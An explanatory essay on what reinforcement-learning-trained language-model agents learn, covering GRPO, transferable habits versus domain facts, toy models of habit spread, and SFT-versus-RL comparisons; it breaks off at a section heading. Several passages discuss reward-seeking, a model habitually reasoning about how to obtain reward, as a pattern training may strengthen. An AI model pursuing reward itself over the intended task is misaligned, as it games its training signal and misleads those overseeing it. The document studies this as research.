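# Transferable habits versus domain knowledge in agents trained by reinforcement learning

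## What an agent can learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the behavior that led to good scores more likely. Developers use it to train language models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. The model sends a command to a website, code base or game, reads the response, and chooses its next command. The score usually depends on whether the agent completed the task.

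Agents trained by reinforcement learning sometimes improve on tasks they never practised. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in a simulated web shop. Its success rate on household chores in a text game called ALFWorld rose from 13% to 23%. After the same training, the 7-billion-parameter version's success rate fell from 27% to 24%.

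The smaller model apparently learned something in the shopping environment that helped it with household tasks. This could have been a general habit, such as looking at the options before choosing, or it could have been information or just practice at writing commands that a program will accept. The difference matters in practice because training environments are expensive. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, note that building one may not even be feasible for proprietary systems. If the gains come from general habits, cheap environments can stand in for expensive ones, but if they come from facts, each domain needs its own training.

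### The agent loop

An agent acts in an environment, a real or simulated system with its own observations, permitted actions and reward. The agent receives an observation, for example the text of a web page. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query or a click. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and this repeats until the task ends or the agent runs out of turns. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

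*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop the form that many later experiments use. It added free text, called a thought, to the things a model may produce at each step. A thought adds to the context, the running text from which the model produces its next step, but doesn't change the environment or bring back an observation.

Answering a single question is the limiting case of an agent's task, in which the rollout ends after one response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways agent training differs from this case: an agent's actions change what happens next, and the agent sees only part of the environment's state. An agent therefore often has to gather information before it can act well, whereas a model solving a self-contained algebra problem already has all the information it needs.

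In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. An environment can reward progress along the way, but many give only an outcome reward, which scores the final result and not the individual steps.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts. For an agent, these might be rollouts by a person or a stronger model. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example more probable given the tokens before it.

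*DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes SFT and reinforcement learning as versions of one formula that differ in where the text comes from and how much weight it gets. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed collection and the weight is always 1, so the model is trained equally to copy a careful check, a product name and a comma. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model generates the text and the weight depends on the reward. The weight can be negative, which means training makes the text less likely.

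The same paper introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind most of the experiments in this field. The model attempts one task several times and the environment scores each attempt. GRPO then turns each score into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt stood above or below its group:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

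Take 8 rollouts of one task, the number Xi and colleagues used. Two succeed and score 1; six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successes lie 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The average squared deviation is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. (The 0.43 assumes division by the full group size, as in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). Software that divides by 7 instead arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

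Rare successes count for more. If only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65; if seven succeed, each gets +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists how the method treats groups with nearly uniform results among its trade-offs. An outcome reward of this kind can strengthen a way of working only on tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

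GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy. But with outcome reward, it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which matters more for what an agent learns. Liu and colleagues apply it to agents this way, assigning one advantage to all the actions in a rollout. If an agent succeeded because it checked the size of a package before buying, the +1.73 applies to the check, but it applies equally to a pointless detour two pages earlier, the brackets around each command and the name of the product.

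### One rollout, taken apart

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the shop used in these experiments for *WebShop*, filling it with 1.18 million products from amazon.com and collecting 12,087 written requests. The agent receives a reward, between 0 and 1, only when it buys a product. The reward is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, multiplied by a factor that drops if the product is of the wrong type.

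*ReAct* shows two attempts at the same request, for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips under $50. Both used PaLM-540B, a Google model, prompted with an example and not trained by reinforcement learning. Both agents began with the same search and saw the same three results. The agent that wrote no thoughts clicked the top result, a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for $85, bought it immediately, and scored 0.125. The agent that wrote thoughts scored 1.0, and its steps drew on different kinds of learned content.

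| Step | What the agent did | What the step draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the key words of the request | Interface convention: the shop takes a search command only on the search page |
| 2 | Compared the three results with the request, and chose to look at some banana crisps whose title did not mention apple cinnamon | Habit: compare candidates and gather information before committing. Domain fact: "crisps" can mean the same goods as "chips" |
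| 3 | Clicked the product's ten-character code | Interface convention |
| 4 | Read the product page and judged that its options fitted the request | Habit: check before a step that cannot be undone |
| 5 | Clicked the flavor, then the pack of 16 | Interface convention: each option needs its own click |
| 6 | Clicked "Buy Now" | Interface convention: this click ends the rollout and triggers the reward |

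A habit is a way of proceeding that makes sense in many tasks. Comparing candidates with the request, for example, would work as well for deciding which of three files contains a bug as for choosing a product. An interface convention is specific to one environment's commands, action format or style of feedback. WebShop's rule that options need separate clicks is useless in a text game, and it isn't knowledge about the products either. A domain fact is information about one subject or system that general procedure cannot supply. One WebShop request asks for sneakers that are "good in rain weather", and the hidden attribute that earns the reward is "waterproof". An agent that compares listings carefully still has to know that shoes suited to rain are likely to be described as waterproof.

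When an agent can look things up, a habit of searching can make up for missing domain knowledge. Yao and colleagues made this point in *ReAct* after fine-tuning PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 successful examples per method. The models trained on rollouts that searched Wikipedia scored higher on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, than those trained on answers without searches. They interpreted this as evidence that training with searches taught a more generalizable skill, while training without them mostly taught the models to memorize facts, some of them possibly false. They did not test the fine-tuned models in a different kind of environment.

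In the shopping example, the two agents handled the commands about equally well, and most of the difference in score came from steps 2 and 4. GRPO cannot detect this. If the two attempts had belonged to one training group, training on the better one would have raised the probability of everything in the table.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the counting of habits

Interest in habits as a product of training grew out of work on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported that self-checking had appeared in a model without anyone teaching it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students,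 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. An intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps.

DeepSeek also counted reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", using a list that three people drew up. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

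These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in all kinds of prose. Responses also grew much longer during training, which alone could raise the count of every word. At step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy then jumped. I would not read the late spike in "wait" as a stage of development, because the limit changed at almost the same time.

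According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's pretraining data already included a large volume of written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have selected and amplified reasoning habits the model already had, rather than created them.

Later work replaced word lists with definitions. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) singled out verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (reasoning from the goal back to the start). *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses six habits, including summarizing what remains to be done, and counts each at most once per response, so repeating a check doesn't raise the count. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses another language model, GPT-4o, to look for each habit in the responses, and reports the share of responses that show it. This is better than counting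 the word "but", although a long response still has more chances to contain at least one check, and the result depends on GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as a check.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing these results often conflate three claims: that agents with certain habits do better, that training strengthens those habits, and that the habits cause gains to transfer to new tasks. Each could be true while the others are false.

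Showing that a habit helps requires comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without it. *ReAct* comes close to this with PaLM-540B, which succeeded on 40.0% of shopping requests when its prompt included thoughts and on 30.1% when it did not. But thoughts combine several habits, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Observing good performers provides weaker evidence. Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of requests, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often than the models did, but they may have succeeded more often because they understood the product pages better.

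Researchers can measure whether training strengthens a habit by counting how often it occurs before and after training, using the same tasks and a fixed definition, and adjusting for rollout length. Even a perfect count can't show whether the habit earned the reward, because training reinforces every token in a successful rollout equally. A harmless mannerism that happens to occur in successful rollouts can therefore become more common too.

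The claim about new tasks is the hardest to establish. Testing it requires changing the habit while leaving facts and interface conventions alone, then measuring whether the gain on new tasks changes too. *FailForge* (2026) illustrates this separation, though it gave coding agents written guidance instead of training them with reinforcement learning. Agents got one more attempt at problems they had failed to solve, with either a "skill", meant to describe a procedure for investigating, or a "hint" tailored to the problem. Agents solved more problems with hints when the guidance was written for the problem they faced. When the experiment swapped guidance between problems from the same code repository, skills kept 59.3% of their benefit and hints kept 20.8%.

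That is good evidence that the skills contained something reusable. But it may not all have been procedure, because problems in the same repository share code structure and conventions, and a skill could have included some of those.

### New tasks and new environments

The repository problem is an example of a wider problem, which is that "new task" can mean two things. Liu and colleagues distinguish unseen tasks in an environment the agent trained in from tasks in a held-out environment, which was not used in training and may have different states, actions and dynamics. They count moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as the first kind, and moving from shopping to mathematical problem solving as the second.

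When an agent succeeds on an unseen request in a familiar shop, we can't tell whether it learned transferable habits or only the shop's commands and facts about its products, because all three are still useful there. In a held-out environment, many of the old commands and facts no longer apply, and gains are usually far smaller. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in WebShop, its average score on WebShop test tasks rose from 28.6 to 86.5, while its average gain across four other environments was 4.75 points.

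The model may have learned general habits despite a small gain of this sort. The other environments differed from the shop in the background knowledge they required, what the agent could observe and what actions it could take, often all at once. An agent that has learned to check its work may still fail because it writes the check as a command that the new environment does not accept.

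## How reward spreads a habit across environments

Suppose developers train an agent in fifty environments, one of which is the web shop. The rule that every product option needs its own click helps the agent earn reward only in the shop, while checking a result before an irreversible step may earn reward in most of the fifty. If being rewarded for checking in one environment also makes the agent slightly more likely to check in the others, then many environments strengthen that habit and only one strengthens the clicking rule. This is the basic reason to expect varied training to favor general habits.

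*Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turns this idea into a toy model. It builds on the behavioral selection model, which holds that reinforcement learning makes a cognitive pattern more common when the pattern correlates with high reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation within an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. A habit is one kind of cognitive pattern. *Physics of RL* uses the example of reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. To make the algebra easier to follow, the worked example here uses a plainer habit, checking. Its numbers are made up.

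### One environment

The toy model sorts every rollout into one of two bins. Either the agent used the habit, or it relied on local tricks, meaning whatever else earns reward in that environment. Let p be the chance that a rollout uses the habit, g the success rate when it does, and l the success rate when it doesn't. Then

expected reward = p·g + (1 − p)·l

Training changes p only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. The toy model summarizes the relevant weights as a single number z, which an S-shaped curve converts into a probability: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A small rise in p raises the expected reward by (g − l) times that rise, and a small rise in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that rise. Multiplying the two gives the push that training exerts on z:

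push = p(1 − p)(g − l)

If the agent checks its work in 5% of rollouts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the rest, the push toward checking is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00475.

The advantages from the previous section give the same number. Average reward is 0.505, so rollouts with checking have an advantage of 0.095. They make up 0.05 of all rollouts, and 0.05 × 0.095 is 0.00475. The research group Geodesic derives the general form, in which the push on a behavior is its advantage times the probability of sampling it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

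Training barely strengthens a useful habit that is rare, because of the factor p. If the agent already checked in half its rollouts, the same ten-point lead would give a push of 0.025, over five times as large. At a starting rate of 0.5%, the push would be about 0.0005. Sampling makes this worse. With eight rollouts per task and a 5% rate, about two groups in three contain no checking at all, so comparing scores within those groups provides no direct evidence about whether checking helps. At a 0.5% rate, 96% of groups contain no checking.

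The success rates also change during training. In *Physics of RL*, g and l can both rise to 100%, and each rises faster when more rollouts use that route. If g and l follow the same S-shaped curve, the push on skill with the habit is p·g(1 − g) = 0.012, and the push on skill with local tricks is (1 − p)·l(1 − l) = 0.2375. Skill with the tricks improves about twenty times as fast, mostly because 95% of rollouts use them. If equal pushes produce equal changes, l catches up with g before checking reaches 5.1% of rollouts. After that, g − l is negative, and training makes checking rarer.

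So an agent trained in a single environment can lose a habit that helped it at the start. According to the essay, a general habit can still prevail over tricks specific to that environment if it starts out ahead and the tricks are slow to catch up, or if the agent gets better at using it quickly enough for it to overtake them. The essay calls this speed of improvement "learnability".

### Fifty environments

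Now add transfer. Suppose there are fifty identical environments, and whatever training does to the habit in one of them carries over to each of the others at half strength, a coupling of 0.5. In any given environment the habit receives its own push plus half a push from each of the other 49:

1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5

A trick that works in only one environment gets a factor of 1. *Physics of RL* separates the transfer of a tendency (how often the agent checks) from the transfer of skill (how well it does when it checks). The table uses a coupling of 0.5 for both.

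| Push on | One environment | Fifty environments | Fifty environments, same total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent checks | 0.00475 | 0.121 | 0.0024 |
| Success when it checks | 0.012 | 0.306 | 0.0061 |
| Success with local tricks | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | 0.00475 |

In the middle column, skill with checking grows faster than skill with local tricks, so checking's lead widens. With enough training, checking appears in nearly every rollout.

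That comparison overstates the benefit of diversity, because fifty environments with the original amount of training in each use fifty times the compute. In the last column, total compute stays fixed and each environment receives a fiftieth of it. The habit's factor is 25.5 ÷ 50 = 0.51 and the trick's is 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02. Spreading the budget therefore roughly halves the push on the habit and cuts the push on each trick by 98%. The ratio between them is still 25.5, but it now comes entirely from the tricks getting less practice.

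With the same compute, checking at first spreads more slowly across fifty environments than it would in one. The compute that would make an agent competent in a single shop could leave an agent trained in fifty environments mediocre in all of them, with the habit hardly more common than before. Variety helps only if training continues long enough for the habit's lead to compound.

The result also depends heavily on the coupling. If the coupling were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the habit's factor in the middle column would be about 2. If the tricks carried over as well as the habit did, both factors would be 25.5 and adding environments would favor neither.

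### Critical diversity and the starting probability

*Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments needed for the general pattern to prevail by the end of training. This number depends on how common the pattern was at the start.

Skill with checking keeps pace with the tricks from the start if the transfer factor makes up for the difference between 0.012 and 0.2375 in the table. That takes a factor of about 20, or 39 environments at a coupling of 0.5. If the agent initially checks in 0.5% of rollouts instead of 5%, it takes a factor of about 207, or 414 environments. These are rough estimates, and the exact thresholds are somewhat lower because checking also becomes more frequent while its initial lead lasts. A habit that starts ten times rarer still needs about ten times as many environments.

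The essay's simulations show a similar relationship between critical diversity and starting probability, which is close to a straight line on log-log axes. Further simulations drop the assumption that all environments are alike. They place the environments at random points in a space, weaken transfer with distance, and vary the starting rates and learning speeds. The relationship looks much the same for three arrangements of the points. But these simulations still assume that the general pattern helps on average and that it transfers at least as well as the local skills, so they can't be evidence for either assumption.

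In the toy model, a developer can help a habit spread by adding environments or by making the habit more common before reinforcement learning starts. The second option usually takes much less work, since a short round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of the habit can be enough.

Geodesic separately studied the effect of a policy's initial action probabilities, using a toy model with one task and three possible actions. When two actions earned the same reward, whichever was more likely at the start came to dominate. When they started equally likely, chance decided which one dominated, because the action that the policy happened to sample more in the first few steps became more probable, and so the policy sampled it even more. Larger batches and smaller updates weakened this effect. The effect could explain how a harmless mannerism becomes a fixed part of an agent's behavior.

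Geodesic also tried unequal rewards, with one approach earning 0.8 on average and another 1.0. If the better approach was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the worse one first and switched later. In that model the better approach always wins eventually, because each approach's reward is fixed. In *Physics of RL*, success rates can improve, so local tricks can become nearly perfect before the policy learns the habit. The habit then earns no extra reward, so the policy never switches to it.

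Training scores may not reveal which outcome occurred. In another of Geodesic's simulations, two patterns of reasoning succeeded equally often on the training task but led to different behavior elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, but only the run that began with more of the favorable pattern did well outside the training task. Geodesic says that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. It points to an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built similar mixtures into language models by supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning could produce a comparable effect in these synthetic cases.

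### Does the algebra fit checking?

The formulas apply to any pattern that either appears in a rollout or doesn't, with a success rate in each case, so they aren't specific to reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its argument applies equally to other patterns that help in a large enough share of training. Checking, exploring before acting and recovering from errors all seem to be patterns of this kind. One reader commented that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, though it isn't reward-seeking.

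But checking is less convenient to model than reward-seeking. The essay assumes that reasoning about reward always increases the reward a model earns, provided the model is intelligent enough, can infer what earns reward, and faces no penalty for long reasoning. Checking does not always increase reward, because an agent with ten turns may need all of them for the task itself.

Suppose checking raises success by ten points in thirty of the fifty environments and lowers it by ten points in the other twenty. With the same coupling of 0.5 and the same starting rates, the push on checking in a helpful environment falls from 25.5 times the single-environment value to 5.5 times. In a harmful environment it is still 4.5 times that value, because transfer from the helpful environments outweighs the local evidence. At least for a while, the agent checks more even where checking lowers its reward. A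 habit that raises reward in most environments can therefore spread to all of them. The agent can avoid the loss if it learns to tell the two kinds of environment apart, but the basic toy model doesn't include that ability.

Another reader objected that the toy model has no term for how much training a pattern takes to learn. If one general pattern can replace many separate skills, a model might adopt it just because it is easier to learn. If the pattern only works on top of the local skills, learning it may not be worth the effort when the model could improve those skills instead. Checking seems close to the second case, because an agent can use it to find out that it chose the wrong product but not which product is right. Checking also uses turns and tokens. When an agent fails because it hits a turn limit, the toy model already counts this as a lower g. When checking only makes a successful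 rollout longer, an outcome reward stays the same.

The essay assumes that improving at the task without the general pattern does nothing for performance with it, but calls this probably quite unrealistic. The assumption is wrong for checking, because an agent that learns where the shop lists package sizes will use that knowledge whether or not it checks before buying. The essay also sketches a variant in which local learning raises g, and predicts that the general pattern would win more easily there. That makes sense, since the tricks could no longer catch up through practice alone.

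The two bins are also crude, because a single rollout may contain a useful check, a pointless one and a missed opportunity for a third. The definition that Betley quotes comes with a stricter measure called influence, which is how far a pattern is responsible for the AI's actions, judged by what the AI would have done without it. A habit can appear in every rollout, making p equal to 1 in the toy model, and still have almost no influence.

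The most important assumption is that habits transfer between environments. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) restates the framework in terms of tendencies and skills that spread between domains according to how similar the domains are, and says that researchers still struggle to predict what a given change in training will reinforce. Training might strengthen a tendency in general or tie it to features of the environments where it was rewarded. An agent could learn to check before making a purchase but never check before deleting a file. The coupling between shopping and file management would then be close to zero, even if the habit looks general to a person. Only experiments can determine the strength of this coupling, and those that look for environment features that predict transfer come later.

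### What researchers have tested

*Physics of RL* offers simulated equations as evidence, reports no experiments on language models, and proposes tests for others to run. Researchers would create a set of environments in which a chosen pattern gives a measurable advantage, use supervised fine-tuning to make the pattern common enough for training to find, and then train on each environment separately. They could check whether the pattern's frequency follows an S-shaped curve, whether a larger advantage makes it spread faster, and how much of the change appears in environments left out of training. Training on larger subsets of the environments would then show whether a pattern that starts out rarer can win when there are more environments. The essay argues for small purpose-built experiments on the grounds that existing training runs are hopelessly difficult to analyze in this way.

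Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, want researchers to use such measurements to compare and test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

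Apollo Research reports verifying the framework on several training pipelines and models. This is an advance over simulation because it shows that researchers can measure the pressures on a trait during actual training. It does not show that variety spreads useful habits. Testing that would require training the same starting model with the same compute on different numbers of environments, then counting how often the habit appears in held-out environments. The evidence on the essay's original example is also unsettled, because vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce on the open model Olmo 3 an effect that Apollo and OpenAI had found.

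Some indirect evidence supports describing training with very few numbers. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed how weights changed in 8 language models under 7 algorithms. The single dominant direction of change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and developed roughly linearly over training. One number like z may therefore be a more reasonable summary than it first appears. But a single direction in the weights could carry several things at once, such as a habit of checking and a preferred answer format, and the result does not separate them.

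### What imitation does differently

Supervised fine-tuning can also spread a habit. With the same two bins, if a share q of the example texts contain the habit and the model produces it with probability p, the push on z is q − p. If half the examples contain checking and the model checks 5% of the time, the push is 0.45, about 95 times the 0.00475 from reinforcement learning. This is why a little fine-tuning can establish a rare habit quickly.

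That formula doesn't include the success rates g and l, so fine-tuning makes a useless habit more common just as fast as a useful one if the two are equally frequent in the examples. The increase stops when the model shows the habit as often as the examples do.

Choosing the examples by their results changes this. Suppose developers sample rollouts from the model itself and fine-tune only on the successful ones. Checking appears in 5% of all rollouts but in 5.94% of the successes (0.03 ÷ 0.505), so the push is 0.0094. This equals the reinforcement learning push, 0.00475, divided by the average reward of 0.505, because keeping only successes selects examples by reward. This suggests that much of the difference between the two methods should depend on where the example texts come from and how many there are.

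In 2025, Chu and colleagues put the contrast more strongly with a claim that became a slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes." Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether the claim holds when both methods get comparable data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on other mathematics and on twelve broader benchmarks, including science questions and action planning. Training with GRPO raised its average scores from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the broader benchmarks.

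The first supervised fine-tuning runs used one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all. One set of solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and another came from the version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. Training on either set raised math performance to about the level of GRPO but left the model behind GRPO on the broader benchmarks, where the Qwen3-14B solutions gave the worse results. A mixture of 70% solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better than either set alone.

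The comparison was uneven because GRPO had used eight rollouts per problem and fine-tuning only one. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the fine-tuning set. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number used in GRPO, fine-tuning came close to GRPO on the broader benchmarks. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number of rollouts, made fine-tuning as good as GRPO or slightly better. Fine-tuning on a set of the same size, with 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, clearly beat GRPO.

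Copying wrong answers helped, and Hou and colleagues suggest this is because failed solutions still contain correct intermediate steps. They had another model label the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on these sets used the rare methods more often and solved more of the broader questions with them. Varied examples seem to have some of the same effect as varied environments in the toy model.

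These results refute the slogan as a general law about the two algorithms, at least for this model and these tasks. They are weaker evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning finds solutions worth copying, because the best fine-tuning set took nine-tenths of its solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning outside mathematics may come from learning to finish the response with an answer in the expected place. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2, the GRPO model 45.7, and the model fine-tuned on a single Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1. Guessing should yield about 10, so a score of 1.1 suggests that the model mostly failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and another benchmark, BBH, where GRPO raised the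 score from 10.9 to 42.9, together account for more than half of GRPO's ten-point average gain. GRPO barely changed the score on GroundCocoa, from 34.7 to 34.8.

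## What reinforcement learning does to factual knowledge

Training can spread a habit such as checking just by making it more frequent, because the agent can already do it. But if an agent doesn't know the domain fact that a shop labels shoes for rainy weather "waterproof", training has to put that word into its weights, and the low reward for a failed purchase does not contain the word.

### How much information a reward carries

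Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, turn this into a bound. Suppose a model attempts a prompt k times and receives a reward R each time. The model wrote the attempts itself, so without the rewards they contain nothing that would help it do better. The useful information is all in the rewards, which carry at most

k · H(R) bits per prompt

Here H(R) is the entropy of the reward, the average information in one score. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise,

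H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is never more than 1 bit, and it falls toward zero as success becomes very rare or very common.

A table of 100 random digits holds about 332 bits, since each digit holds log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A model that knows nothing about the table guesses a digit correctly one time in ten, and the reward for such a guess carries 0.47 bits. At that rate, learning the table takes about 700 rollouts. A guesser who remembered every failed digit would need about 540, because eliminating digits improves the odds. GRPO does not keep a record of failed digits. In 43% of groups of eight guesses, all eight are wrong and the model learns nothing. SFT needs only 100 examples to present the whole table, since each example shows the correct digit.

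Longer facts are far harder to learn from reward. If the answer is a name of six random letters, a guess is correct about once in 300 million attempts, so the reward for each guess provides on average roughly a ten-millionth of a bit of information.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, outcome reward teaches a fixed number of bits per rollout, however many tokens the model writes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and therefore treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle.

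One answer to the puzzle is that habits take very few bits to specify. In the toy model of checking, a single number z determined how often the agent checked. Morris and colleagues tested how small a useful change to a real model can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's original weights and adds changes to them in a few fixed, random directions. Training adjusts only the size of the change in each direction.

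Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, before training on 7,500 of them. GRPO raised the score to 91% by adjusting 13 parameters and to 95% by adjusting 120. SFT reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, which is too few to store even one of the random tables described above, so the model can't have learned many facts from that update.

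Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. They also propose that the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning arises because SFT uses some of the few parameters to learn irrelevant wording. In reinforcement learning, the rewards strengthen a feature unrelated to success in some rollouts and weaken it in others, and these effects cancel out over many samples.

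The main result depends on the set-up, though. In a second set of runs, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8%. The gain was larger on harder material. The average score over six math benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for similar results, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

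The bound also implies that reinforcement learning should store facts slowly, but it doesn't rule out storing many of them over a full training run. The GSM8K runs used four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, or about 90,000 rewards. At a 76% success rate, those rewards could carry up to 70,000 bits, enough for about 200 random tables.

### A library with new names

In *SE-BENCH*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models store new facts. They gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and rewrote the documentation to match. For example, `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`. The coding problems are easy, since each was included only after three strong models had solved it with ordinary NumPy. A model should therefore solve nearly all of them if it has memorized the new names and none if it hasn't. Function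 names are partly interface conventions, but a model has to memorize them as it would any arbitrary fact.

The models had almost no chance of guessing the names, so they wrote their training solutions with access to the documentation. Yuan and colleagues then removed the documentation and trained the models to produce the same solutions without it. This matters for the information argument because the rollouts contained names that the models couldn't have produced alone, so the models could learn facts from the text as well as from the rewards.

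Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct solutions raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0% to 39.6% on test problems that needed one function, and to 11.6% on problems that needed several. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, left it at 0% on both. Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama3.2-3B, and two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. SFT worked even when Qwen3-8B invented the practice problems itself, reaching 22.5% on single-function problems, while Absolute Zero, a reinforcement learning method in which the model also invents its own problems, scored 0%.

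To find the cause, they began with reinforcement learning code set up to imitate SFT. It gave correct solutions a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, and used a high learning rate and large batches. This setup scored 51.0% on single-function problems. Lowering the learning rate or shrinking the batch reduced the score to 31.7%. Restoring either of two standard parts of GRPO, the clipping rule or the normalized advantages, reduced it to zero.

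Clipping limits how much training on one batch can change a token's probability. Once the probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value at the start of the batch, training stops pushing it up until the next batch. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a word that starts at 5% needs about 13 batches to reach 50%. A function name that starts at one in a million needs about 72, but each function appears in fewer than three of the 718 training problems on average. Clipping therefore hinders learning a new name much more than it hinders strengthening a habit the model already shows sometimes.

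The normalized advantages do harm because some of them are negative. Yuan and colleagues suggest that negative updates erase new associations before they settle, but leave the exact mechanism open. Another possible reason is that the advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero. If seven rollouts succeed and one fails, and all eight copied the right name from the documentation, the name gets +0.38 seven times and −2.65 once, which cancels. GRPO reinforces what distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones, so it doesn't reinforce a fact that they all contain. This cancellation can't explain everything, because Qwen3-8B sometimes used old NumPy names even with the documentation in view. In groups where that caused the failures, the right name should have had a positive total.

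Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the set-up did not train on the same prompt that produced the rollout. When Yuan and colleagues did use the same prompt, keeping the documentation in view throughout, models trained with GRPO and with SFT both scored 0% on tests without it. The models had learned to use the documentation but not to remember it. Likewise, an agent that can always look up a fact may get better at looking it up without learning it.

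Reinforcement learning did help once SFT had stored some of the function names. GRPO after SFT raised Qwen3-8B from 39.6% to 54.4% on single-function problems and from 11.6% to 17.9% on the others. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify 100 failures from before GRPO and 100 from after it. Calls to array methods that don't exist fell from 37% of failures to 10%. In one case, the model had tried to add up an array with a `sum` method that the new library lacks. After GRPO, it used Python's built-in `sum` function. Errors in recalling function names and parameters did not fall significantly. The model had learned the habit of falling back on code that would work, but it had not corrected its memory of the library.

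### Detailed feedback, and still few facts

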